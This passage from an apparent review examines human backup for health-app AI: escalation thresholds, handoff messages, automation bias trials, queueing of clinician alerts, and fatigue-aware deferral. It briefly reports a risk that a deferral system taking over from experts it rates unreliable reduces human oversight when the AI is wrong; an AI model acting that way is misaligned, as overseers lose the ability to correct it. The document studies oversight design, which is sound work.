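Small changes to a prompt can matter as well. After the first 50 transcripts, Szoke and colleagues added an instruction about potential harm to minors to ASTRA's prompt and tested it on 50 new ones. Its sensitivity for rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist was 0.79 before the change and 0.55 after it. The new prompt may not have caused the drop, because the two sets of transcripts were different and each had only about a dozen such cases. Running both prompts on all 100 transcripts would have made the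 cause easier to identify. A retest should therefore include old cases for comparison, and new ones because developers can tune a system to cases they have already seen.

Each version also needs several runs. Kim and colleagues ran their system five times on each of 100 readings. It gave the same urgency level all five times for 83 readings, but the level varied for the other 17 even though the system hadn't changed. If a new version differs from the old one on 10 readings in a single run, that could be ordinary variation.

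A service needs a new drill when its staffing changes, even if the software stays the same. A service that replaces two night nurses with one on-call doctor has changed who receives the alert, how quickly that person can respond and who the backup is. A benchmark would not detect these changes. Liu and Liu say that if demand for supervision exceeds capacity, the service should give the AI less to do or add supervisors rather than suppress safety-critical alerts.

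A service should also decide in advance when it will stop. If an alert about a suicidal user reaches nobody, for example, that alone justifies an immediate pause. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when the data it needs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits. It also recommends having a procedure ready for restoring an earlier version.

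Audit limits trade false alarms against slow detection. Suppose a service accepts a miss rate of 0.2% among unescalated chats and reads 480 of them a month, so it expects to find about one miss. If it pauses whenever it finds four or more, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 1.7% of months, or roughly once in five years. But if the true rate rises to 0.625%, the audit has a 35% chance of finding four or more in any given month, and the service will take almost three months on average to notice. A limit of three would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

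A service can stay open after its AI is stopped. Liu and Liu propose keeping the monitoring, the record of unfinished tasks and the route to a human in place after the agent loses its permission to act. Better figures alone would not restore that permission, and any renewal would cover only a defined scope and period.

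## What the professional receives and how well they then decide

The argument for human backup rests on the assumption that professionals do better than the AI on the cases it passes to them, which are often its hardest. How well they do also depends on what they get to read.

### Are the AI's hard cases also hard for people?

Konuk, Welch and colleagues tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024. The 17,119 images came from 3,652 patients in eight countries, with a tissue diagnosis for comparison. Sixty-six doctors had judged the scans, about 14 per patient. The researchers calculated what would have happened if an image classifier had decided the cases where its uncertainty was low and a doctor had decided the rest.

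Both the doctors and the classifier made more mistakes on cases where the classifier was unsure. The classifier's error rate rose faster as its confidence fell, so below a certain level of confidence the doctors did better. The two together did better than either alone. On images from ultrasound machines that the classifier hadn't seen in training, their joint F1 score was about 4% higher than that of the doctors or the classifier, and the doctors spent 75% less time.

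To find the best share of cases to refer, Konuk and colleagues add up all the errors, whoever makes them. Suppose there are 1,000 scans:

| AI's confidence | Scans | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if a doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 28 (4%) | 56 (8%) |
| Medium | 200 | 30 (15%) | 28 (14%) |
| Low | 100 | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |

With no referrals, there are 98 errors. Referring the 100 low-confidence scans reduces this to 83, although the doctors get a quarter of those scans wrong. Referring the medium group too gives 81, so 200 extra readings prevent only two errors. Referring every scan gives 109, because the doctors make twice as many mistakes as the AI on the easy scans.

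In the real data, the best share of cases to refer was 40% for one version of the classifier and 5% for another. The best share was larger at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, so a threshold chosen in one clinic may not suit another.

These doctors had the same images as the classifier and no way to learn more. A nurse can phone the patient, which probably gives her a bigger advantage. But no handoff took place, because the doctors had judged the scans in advance, without knowing which ones the classifier would pass on. The calculation assumes that they would have decided the same way if they had known.

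### Telling clinicians that the AI has deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read the records of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions for each patient.

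Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI model that scored each cause from 0 to 100. For one randomly chosen group, the model showed all its scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, it withheld the wrong scores and displayed a message that it "defers to you". These are the results for the decisions on which the model was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld a correct score:

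| | Clinician alone | AI's score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring removed the unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had caused, but it did not reduce the number of needed treatments that clinicians missed. Out of 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 when they worked alone and 42 when they were told that the AI was deferring. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the causes that the model did score.

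Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience could explain this, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

This was an online survey, and every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the result. The researchers also decided when the model would defer by looking at the correct diagnoses, which no real system can do. Using a confidence signal instead would let some wrong scores through and withhold more correct ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which covers a model that reads medical images, reports good results but similarly cautions that ranking decisions well by confidence doesn't make a model safe to deploy, and that how people respond to deferral is still an open question.

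The result matters most for handoffs that give only part of an answer. If the app reports that the dizzy man's heart rate is normal but doesn't mention his tablets, the nurse may assume the tablets are not a concern. It is safer for the app to report that it has not assessed whether the new dose is the cause.

### What the message should contain

The I-PASS handover scheme, which Liu and Liu propose adapting for AI agents, helps prevent such gaps by giving each kind of information a fixed place. In its last part, *synthesis by the receiver*, the person taking over restates the case in their own words.

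Here is a possible I-PASS message to the nurse in the Tuesday case, who has never spoken to the man before. The reason for the escalation and what the app has already told him come under situation awareness:

> *Illness severity.* Call this evening. He has not mentioned fainting, a fall or chest pain, but the app did not ask.
>
> *Patient summary.* He is 61 and uses the app for exercise and blood pressure. His doctor doubled the dose of one of his tablets on Saturday, and he has been dizzy on standing since. The app has no record of which tablet it is. At 18:55 he asked whether to skip his walk.
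>
> *Action list.* Ask about falls and fainting. Get blood pressure readings sitting and standing. Find out the drug and the dose. Decide whether the prescriber needs to know tonight. Answer his question about the walk.
>
> *Situation awareness and contingency planning.* The app escalated because it estimated a 71% chance that its answer was right, below the 95% threshold. It told him that a nurse would call and that he should ring the emergency number if he faints or gets chest pain. It gave no advice on the walk or the tablets. If he does not answer two calls, ring his daughter. The full conversation is attached.
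>
> *Synthesis by the receiver.* Please write what you are taking on.

The nurse might write: "Mine. Dizzy since dose increase, calling now, will ring the prescriber if his pressure drops when he stands." The note takes her fifteen seconds and shows more understanding than clicking "accept" would. If she had written that he was dizzy after exercise, the system or a colleague could have caught the mistake.

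The message separates what the man has denied from what nobody has asked him. It also gives the reason for the escalation in a form the nurse can use. From "Confidence 71%" alone, the nurse might think the app was fairly sure he was fine, when the number refers to an answer about a walk and the nurse hasn't seen that answer.

Vedadi and colleagues describe SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) as the dominant format for this kind of communication between physicians, and cite evidence that using it routinely improves safety. After interviewing ten outpatient physicians, however, they chose the older SOAP note for their own system. It has a *subjective* part for what the patient reports, an *objective* part for measurements and findings, an *assessment* and a *plan*. SOAP works well as a record of a consultation, but it has no set place for what the sender has already told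 the patient or for the receiver's reply, so a service that uses it for handoffs should add both.

### Transcript, summary or suggested answer

The sample message is an AI-written summary with the transcript attached. A service could instead send the transcript alone, add the AI's suggested answer to the summary, or send the case with no opinion from the AI.

The transcript contains everything the patient wrote, but the nurse has to find the line about Saturday's dose, perhaps in weeks of messages about step counts. A summary is quicker to read, but the nurse can't see what it leaves out. In one of the AMIE system's notes, the summary omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and the note then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. That reasoning would have seemed sound to someone who read only the note.

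People also invent or misremember details. Vedadi and colleagues report a rate of 12.5% for the AI, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who did the same task. The reviewing physicians could correct these details, and their screen showed the transcript beside the note, as the physicians interviewed beforehand had asked. Google Research reports that in the AMIE clinic study in Boston, the patient's own doctor also received a transcript and a summary.

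Miura and colleagues argue that fluent AI text is harder to check, because a draft that looks finished encourages clinicians to trust it too early and to check a judgment instead of forming their own. They call the burden of this checking a "verification tax". Their article is an opinion piece, but the gallbladder note is consistent with their argument.

Experiments that give clinicians the same escalated case in all four forms are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of summaries with a suggested answer and studies of wrong suggestions.

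### Physicians reviewing AMIE's consultations

Vedadi and colleagues compared the notes and messages that AMIE drafted for a physician's approval with those of two groups of clinicians who did the same job under the same ban on individual advice. One group was 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Patient actors played each of the 60 scenarios three times, once with the AI and once with each group. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Independent physicians rated the results.

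| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct top diagnosis, by an automated grader | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message to the patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Reviewing an AMIE case took the physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study with different participants. In the AMIE study itself, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer.

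The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the junior physicians' cases. Part of this difference may be regression towards the mean, since AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. Edits to AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up but worsen the choice of tests. In 43.3% of AMIE's cases, the independent raters thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message to the patient appropriately.

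The study can't show how well physicians handle the cases an AI is unsure about, because the AI passed on every case, whether or not it was sure. The results therefore don't establish that physicians are no use as a backup. In interviews, reviewers also complained that they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly, the tasks where a human would have the clearest advantage. None of the clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working, and the patients were actors in text chats, playing cases with known diagnoses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

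But the result is evidence against assuming that an AI's draft is safe because a physician signed it. A physician who can only read and edit the draft may not improve a good one much or notice what is missing from a bad one.

### What wrong suggestions do to clinicians

In two randomised trials, researchers planted errors in an AI's suggestions to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

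The physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was probably larger on the cases with flawed suggestions, since the other three suggestions in that group were sound. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether having GPT-4o available was worse than having no AI. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

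*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, GPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

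This result is encouraging for services that want to send a confidence signal with a suggestion, but the signal came from outside the model that made the suggestion. Other models should also find planted errors easy to spot. If all the models share a misconception, the light will be green despite the error. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

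Many of the people who receive handoffs are nurses, and there is less evidence on them. In exploratory results from Jabbour and colleagues, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. A correct AI recommendation made the odds of a correct decision about ten times higher, and an incorrect one lowered accuracy.

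Tajima's own study is a computer simulation of nurses, with no nurses in it. It assumes that

error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy),

where reliance is the share of the AI's answers that the nurse follows. With Tajima's coefficients, reliance for a newcomer on a complex task is about 0.67 + 0.30 × accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the newcomer follows the AI 94% of the time and makes errors in 9% of cases. At 50% accuracy she still follows it 82% of the time, and errors rise to 41%. Keeping errors below 10% requires an AI that is right at least 89% of the time.

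These numbers aren't a safety standard, because the link between accuracy and reliance comes from 3,502 laypeople who predicted, with a computer's help, whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and complexity on theory. In the data, every agreement with the computer also counts as reliance, although people would often have given the same answer without it. The formula leaves out the mistakes that nurses make on their own. The useful part is the mechanism, in which a weak AI does more damage than its users expect if their trust falls more slowly than its accuracy.

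### Should the nurse see the AI's opinion?

Supporters of showing the AI's suggestion can point to the wound experiment, where correct advice helped a great deal, and to AMIE's better coverage of warning symptoms. A tired nurse may not think of a new blood pressure tablet as a cause of dizziness, and a suggestion would remind her. Speed is a weaker argument. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case, against 565 for those with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, but having access to it didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, so clinicians can also do worse by ignoring good advice.

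The case against showing the professional the AI's answer is anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their judgment towards it. This is a particular problem for escalated cases, because the AI's answers are least reliable there. Mariya's Qwen model, for example, was wrong on about 52% of the English exam questions outside its most confident fifth, so if a service escalated those questions with the model's answers attached, more than half of those answers would be wrong. A stronger model would make fewer errors overall, but as long as its confidence signal works, its escalated answers will still be less accurate than its average.

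The strongest support for the view that clinicians can sort good advice from bad comes from the guided deferral pilot by Strong and colleagues, in which the model's reasoning helped every participant on uncertain cases. Participants saw that reasoning only after judging the case alone, whereas physicians in the Pakistani trial could read the suggestion before forming a view. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the order may not explain the different results, but having clinicians judge the case first is easy to copy.

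Hiding the AI's opinion has drawbacks too, as the missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues show. A nurse who knows the AI has an opinion but can't see it may also waste time guessing what it is.

It seems best to send the nurse the facts, the reason for the escalation and the open questions first, with the transcript attached, and to let her open the AI's suggested answer once she has noted her own view. She has to form a view anyway, so noting it adds a few seconds. Possible emergencies should be an exception. If the app flags a possible heart attack, the message should begin with that warning, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. A suggestion that the patient is probably fine should wait, since a nurse who believes it may never ask the question that would have shown it was wrong.

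## Workload and response time for clinicians and coaches

The last premise of the argument for human backup is that a service can sustain it. This depends on how long each alert takes, when alerts arrive, and how hours of answering them affect the people on duty. On a busy evening, the few seconds a nurse spends noting her own view add to the wait of every patient still in the queue.

### How many minutes one alert takes

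Suppose the nurse needs 3 minutes to read the message and transcript, 8 minutes to talk to a patient who answers, and 3 minutes to write up the case. Each unanswered call takes 2 minutes, and she calls each patient up to three times. If patients answer 60% of calls, she reaches 94% of them and makes about 0.6 unanswered calls per alert. The average alert takes 3 + 7.5 + 1.2 + 3 minutes, or a little under 15.

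If patients pick up only 40% of calls, the average minutes per alert barely change, because the extra unanswered calls take about as long as the conversations that no longer happen. But the reach rate falls to 78%, which a manager who tracks only minutes per alert would miss.

Alerts can also create work for other people. If one in five requires a five-minute call between the nurse and the prescribing doctor, each alert adds an average of one minute of work for each of them. At 15 minutes each, the 590 alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take almost 150 hours.

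A service has to employ enough people to cover all its operating hours, even when they have little work. A small service that gets one alert an hour keeps its nurse busy for only a quarter of her shift. But a week has 168 hours, so having one nurse on duty round the clock takes about four and a half full-time posts of 37.5 hours, before holidays and sickness. On-call cover from home is cheaper, but responses take longer because the nurse has to wake up and log in, and she may have a normal shift the next morning.

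### Why the wait grows faster than the number of alerts

Two clinicians who take 15 minutes per case can together handle eight alerts an hour. At six alerts an hour, they are busy 75% of the time. The *Erlang C formula*, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges in 1917, shows why they may struggle with even one more alert an hour.

Let λ be the number of alerts per hour, μ the number of cases one clinician can finish per hour, and c the number of clinicians. The workload a is λ ÷ μ, and the share of time that each clinician is busy, ρ, is a ÷ c. For two clinicians, the probability that a new alert has to wait is

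C = X ÷ (1 + a + X), where X = (a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − ρ),

and the mean wait is C ÷ (cμ − λ). With six alerts an hour and μ = 4:

- a = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and ρ = 0.75
- X = 1.125 ÷ 0.25 = 4.5
- C = 4.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5 + 4.5) = 0.64
- mean wait = 0.64 ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes

With seven alerts an hour, C rises to 0.82 and spare capacity falls from two cases an hour to one. The mean wait is therefore 0.82 hours, or about 49 minutes.

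| Alerts per hour | Share of time clinicians are busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.6% |
| 5 | 63% | 10 minutes | 2% |
| 6 | 75% | 19 minutes | 9% |
| 7 | 88% | 49 minutes | 30% |
| 7.5 | 94% | 109 minutes | 55% |

The wait grows this fast because clinicians can't use idle time to handle alerts that haven't arrived yet. If no alerts arrive between 7:00 and 7:20 and five arrive at 7:25, the earlier quiet period doesn't shorten the queue. At seven alerts an hour, handled in order of arrival, three in ten would wait longer than 60 minutes, the limit Kim and colleagues' system sets for emergencies, before a clinician opened the case. The response time is the wait in the table plus 3 minutes of reading, and the time to contact is longer still if the patient doesn't pick up.

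The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times vary a lot (a mean of 15 minutes, with about one case in 20 taking more than 45), that nobody gives up waiting, and that the clinicians have no other duties. Some of these assumptions lengthen the estimated waits. If every case took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. The figures are also long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will have average waits shorter than 49 minutes for its first few hours. But waits could also be longer than estimated, because clinicians usually have other duties and real alerts bunch together more than random ones do, for example when an app asks all its users for a blood pressure reading at eight in the morning.

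When two clinicians are working near capacity, small changes in handling time have a large effect on waits. If better handoff messages cut the average case from 15 minutes to 12, the mean wait at seven alerts an hour falls from 49 minutes to under 12. If a new documentation form adds three minutes to the original 15, the two clinicians can finish only 6.7 cases an hour, so at seven alerts an hour the queue grows until alerts slow down or someone else helps. With cases still averaging 15 minutes, a third clinician would cut the mean wait to 4 minutes.

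A service can also handle urgent alerts first. If one of the seven alerts each hour is urgent and always goes to the front of the queue, it waits 7 minutes on average, while the other six wait 56. The average across all seven is still 49 minutes because sorting adds no capacity. Sorting also works only if the AI recognises which alert is urgent.

### Escalating less when the queue is long

The rule for setting a threshold counted the patient's wait among the downsides of a review, but an extra alert also makes other patients wait longer. With six alerts an hour, the patients who send them wait 116 minutes in total, and with seven they wait 343. Of the additional 227 minutes, 49 are the seventh patient's own wait, and the rest is because the other six each wait about 30 minutes longer.

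Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this into the escalation decision. Unlike the fixed charge that DeSalvo and colleagues use, the charge for a consultation here depends on how many cases are already waiting. The rule works as follows:

1. A question arrives. The language model answers it 20 times, and the share of answers that agree gives the confidence level.
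2. The system takes its current estimate of how often the model is wrong at that level and multiplies it by the cost of an error. This is the expected cost of letting the AI's answer stand.
3. It calculates the *marginal cost* of escalating, which is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from making the queue one case longer.
4. It escalates if the expected cost of an error is greater than the marginal cost. If the queue is full, it can't escalate at all.
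5. When an expert has reviewed an escalated question, the system learns whether the model was right and updates its estimate for that confidence level.

The app estimated a 29% chance that its answer to the dizzy man on the new dose was wrong. If an error carries a loss of 20, letting the answer stand has an expected loss of 5.8. Suppose escalating carries a loss of 1.5 when nobody is waiting, 4 when five cases are waiting and 7 when ten are. The app then alerts the nurse in the first two situations and answers the man itself in the third. As the queue grows, the chance of error needed to trigger an escalation rises from 7.5% to 20% and then to 35%.

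### Why the system learns only from the cases it escalates

The estimate in the second step is the difficult part because the app gets feedback only on the questions it escalates. The nurse's answer to the man's question would show whether the app was right, but if the app answers him itself, he may take his walk or skip it, and the app gets no feedback on whether the advice was good.

As a result, the system corrects underestimates of its accuracy but not overestimates. If it underestimates its accuracy at a certain confidence level, it keeps escalating those answers, the experts keep finding them correct, and the estimate improves. If it overestimates its accuracy, it stops escalating them and gets no more evidence. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time at some level has about a one-in-three chance of getting its first three reviewed answers right. A system that took the resulting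 100% at face value would stop escalating answers at that level, so the error would go undetected.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by deliberately using a low estimate of the model's accuracy and raising that estimate as reviews accumulate. For a run of 100,000 questions, their formula treats three correct answers out of three as an accuracy of about 1%, and 100 out of 100 as 87%. They prove that the extra cost of learning this way grows slowly with the number of questions, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. At the start, however, the method sends experts many answers that were fine. A live service could also learn from the random sample of unescalated chats that it should be reading anyway, although that takes staff time too.

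The tests used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, on two sets of mathematics questions and on MedMCQA. The experts were simulated and always right, so the tests did not account for clinician fatigue, and they involved no patients. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could handle each question before the next one arrived, but it generally reduced costs by a wide margin when they were slower.

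On the medical questions, agreement among the 20 answers was almost no guide to accuracy unless it was unanimous, and even the larger model's unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time. On these questions, a version of the rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning version, measured against a rule that knew the real accuracies from the start.

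These tests also set the penalty for an error at only four times the penalty for a review. With those penalties, the ideal rule under the paper's formula never escalates an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when no one is waiting. It would therefore accept all of the larger model's unanimous medical answers, a fifth of which are wrong. One question arrived per round, but the experts finished one in only 35% of rounds, so the AI had to answer about two thirds of the questions however unsure it was.

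The system also uses only the confidence level, not the question itself, and counts every error equally. A clinic would have to weight errors differently for different kinds of question and keep possible emergencies out of the calculation.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give each human or AI a fixed share of cases, such as 10% for a human expert. They prove that the best policy sets a constant "shadow price" on each one's capacity, subtracts it from their expected accuracy on each case, and gives the case to whoever has the highest result. Suppose the human expert is a nurse whose shadow price is 12 percentage points, and the AI's is zero. She gets a case if she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, but not if she would be right 55% of the time and the AI 50%, because, as in learning to defer, what counts is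 her advantage over the AI. Since her share of the work is fixed, the policy would still send her a tenth of all cases if the share of dangerous ones doubled.

### Should a busy service escalate fewer patients?

Clinicians may well object to any rule of this kind. The man with the dizziness could get a nurse at three in the afternoon but a chatbot's answer at nine in the evening, even if he sent the same message. Whether he needed a professional depends on what he wrote, not on how many others wrote that evening. Withholding the alert replaces a long wait with a missed escalation, which response-time statistics don't count.

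One argument for escalating fewer cases when the queue is long is that escalating everyone also rations care. Some patients then wait an hour and a half, and one of them may be sicker than a patient whose case the rule would hold back. This is a good argument for holding back questions about snacks on a busy evening. It is much weaker for anything dangerous, because a nurse can look through the waiting alerts and call the worst case first, but only if that case has been escalated.

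*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a system in which control passes between an AI and a human, and varies the fixed cost of having the human in charge. When that cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the average number of incidents rose by almost a quarter, from 5.05 to 6.20, in runs that began with the AI in control. The humans worked harder while they were in charge, but they were in charge for so much less time that their total effort fell. In the more turbulent conditions, the final quality of the outcome improved despite the incidents. The model is abstract and includes no patients, but it illustrates how a policy can be optimal by its own criteria and still produce more incidents when human control becomes more expensive.

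Liu and Liu give the better reply, that a service whose alerts exceed its capacity should let the AI do less or add staff. But if the app stops answering questions about medication and those questions go to the same two nurses who handle the alerts, their queue gets longer. Letting the AI do less helps only if the service takes on fewer patients, or if it can send them elsewhere, such as to a pharmacy line that is open in the evening, and tells them so before they start typing.

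Counting last month's alerts is also not enough to decide how many staff to add. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) argues that demand for experts depends on how available they are, so past requests can misstate how much capacity a system needs. If the escalation rule holds cases back when the queue is long, the log will understate the need for staff. One remedy is to record every case the rule would have escalated if the queue had been empty. Past requests can also overstate the need. In the paper's model, adding experts can make it best for the AI to try a fix first and ask for advice only if the fix fails, which reduces the expected number of requests. That approach may suit a software fault, but it is a bad idea for a patient whose treatment window could close while the AI tries a fix.

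### Tired experts and expert drift

The queue formula doesn't account for changes in a nurse's performance during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This means false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 scans without cancer. Late morning is early for exhaustion, so hours worked may not fully explain the difference. But if nurses who answer alerts show a similar pattern, they will pass more patients on to doctors as the shift goes on, adding to the doctors' queue.

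*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in attention and accuracy during long or repetitive tasks. It cites a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical, though a single case can't show that the workload caused the error.

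Clinicians who supervise live, as in the AMIE clinic study, seem particularly likely to lose concentration, because they are watching for an event that hardly ever happens. A service that relied on live supervision for a year would need to check whether its supervisors still noticed such events.

Zhang and colleagues account for fatigue when deciding which cases the AI should defer to a human expert. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises at first and then declines with fatigue. In one of their example curves, it starts at 90%, soon peaks at 100%, falls to 85% after about three eighths of a full session's cases, and ends near 70%. The system tracks how many cases the expert has handled, sends the hard ones before fatigue sets in, and leaves more to the AI later. It also keeps the expert's share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit. The system did better than earlier methods on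 several sets of images. However, the simulation includes no rest within a session and assumes that every case is equally tiring.

Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right, rather than assuming a fixed curve. For their test on chest X-rays, they took the pattern of expert performance from a study of trainee radiologists, whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after a midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. They exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a random image with a finding scores higher than a random image without it. For the general group of patients, the combined system scored 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a version trained without regard to the time of day. The size of that gain depends partly on the exaggeration.

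A smaller test used three people's real labels for everyday photographs, kept in their original order. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the 0.8-point rise could be due to chance.

In the earlier threshold example, if the nurse's error rate rose from 3% to 10% as she tired, the AI should escalate only when its chance of error was above 15%, instead of 8%. This makes sense if the only choice is between the tired nurse and the AI, as in both sets of simulations, but a real service can also send in a colleague or give her a break.

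Mou and colleagues warn that an AI that takes over from experts it rates as unreliable can reduce human oversight just when the AI is wrong, and they want experts to be able to override it. A system that rarely defers to an expert also can't detect that the expert has recovered. Its record of each expert's mistakes could become a way to monitor staff, which they say the service should not allow. The system may not need such a record. When they withheld all feedback about the simulated photo labellers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because most of the benefit came from the time pattern learned in training. If that carries over to clinics, a service could get much of the benefit by planning breaks and shift lengths around known patterns.

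### Alert fatigue and the loss of easy cases

Even well-rested nurses can stop reading alerts carefully when most of them turn out to be unneeded. This is *alert fatigue*, and it can make a more sensitive system less safe. Suppose one system escalates 90% of serious cases and sends so few alerts that nurses handle 95% of them properly. About 86 of every 100 serious cases then get proper attention. A second system escalates 95% of serious cases but sends three times as many alerts, and the nurses, used to false alarms, handle only 85% of them properly. About 81 of every 100 serious cases then get proper attention, even though the second system scores higher on tests of sensitivity.

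The 95% and 85% are invented, but their real values are what a service would most need to know. The evaluations of escalation described so far count alerts or judge whether they were justified, but don't track how the same nurse responds to alerts over months. A service can use drills to measure this, planting a similar serious alert every few weeks and checking whether the response gets slower or less thorough. Until it has such figures, it can't tell how many extra alerts a gain in sensitivity is worth.

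Good escalation also leaves clinicians with a harder mix of work. Suppose a nurse used to handle 100 messages, 80 easy ones that took 5 minutes each and 20 hard ones that took 20 minutes each. That came to 800 minutes, or an average of 8 per message. If the AI handles all the easy ones, she still has 400 minutes of work, so the AI has taken 80% of her messages but saved only half her time. Her average message now takes 20 minutes, and a manager who still plans for 8 would assign her two and a half times as many as she can handle.

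Workload depends on the mix of cases as well as the time they take. A clinician who sees only escalated cases loses the easy messages, which gave her some relief between difficult conversations and kept her familiar with how harmless dizziness usually sounds. A coach who hears only from clients in trouble may likewise lose sight of how many are doing well. The simulations of fatigue probably understate this strain. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on how hard the cases are, which their simulation leaves out, and Saketos and colleagues say that low-confidence questions may also take longer to review. A service could mix some routine cases back in or rotate staff between alerts and ordinary appointments, but either would use up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

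### What a trial of AI-allocated therapist time found

Some of the best evidence on staff time comes from a randomised trial that predates language-model chatbots. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) tested AI support for cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people change how they think about and cope with a problem. The 278 participants were US Department of Veterans Affairs patients with chronic back pain. According to the trial's protocol, published under the same title, only half of the department's patients had access to a therapist trained in this treatment.

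One group was offered ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. The other group answered short automated calls every day about how they were doing. Each week, the AI used their answers to recommend a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message with no live contact. It therefore recommended more therapist time based on the patient's progress rather than on uncertainty in the system's answers. The AI used reinforcement learning, which means it learned from the results of its earlier choices.

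The AI-supported group used less than half as much therapist time as the other group. After three months, its average score on a 24-point disability questionnaire, where lower is better, was 0.72 points lower than the other group's (95% interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher). This showed that the treatment was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. After six months, 37% of the AI-supported group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the other group.

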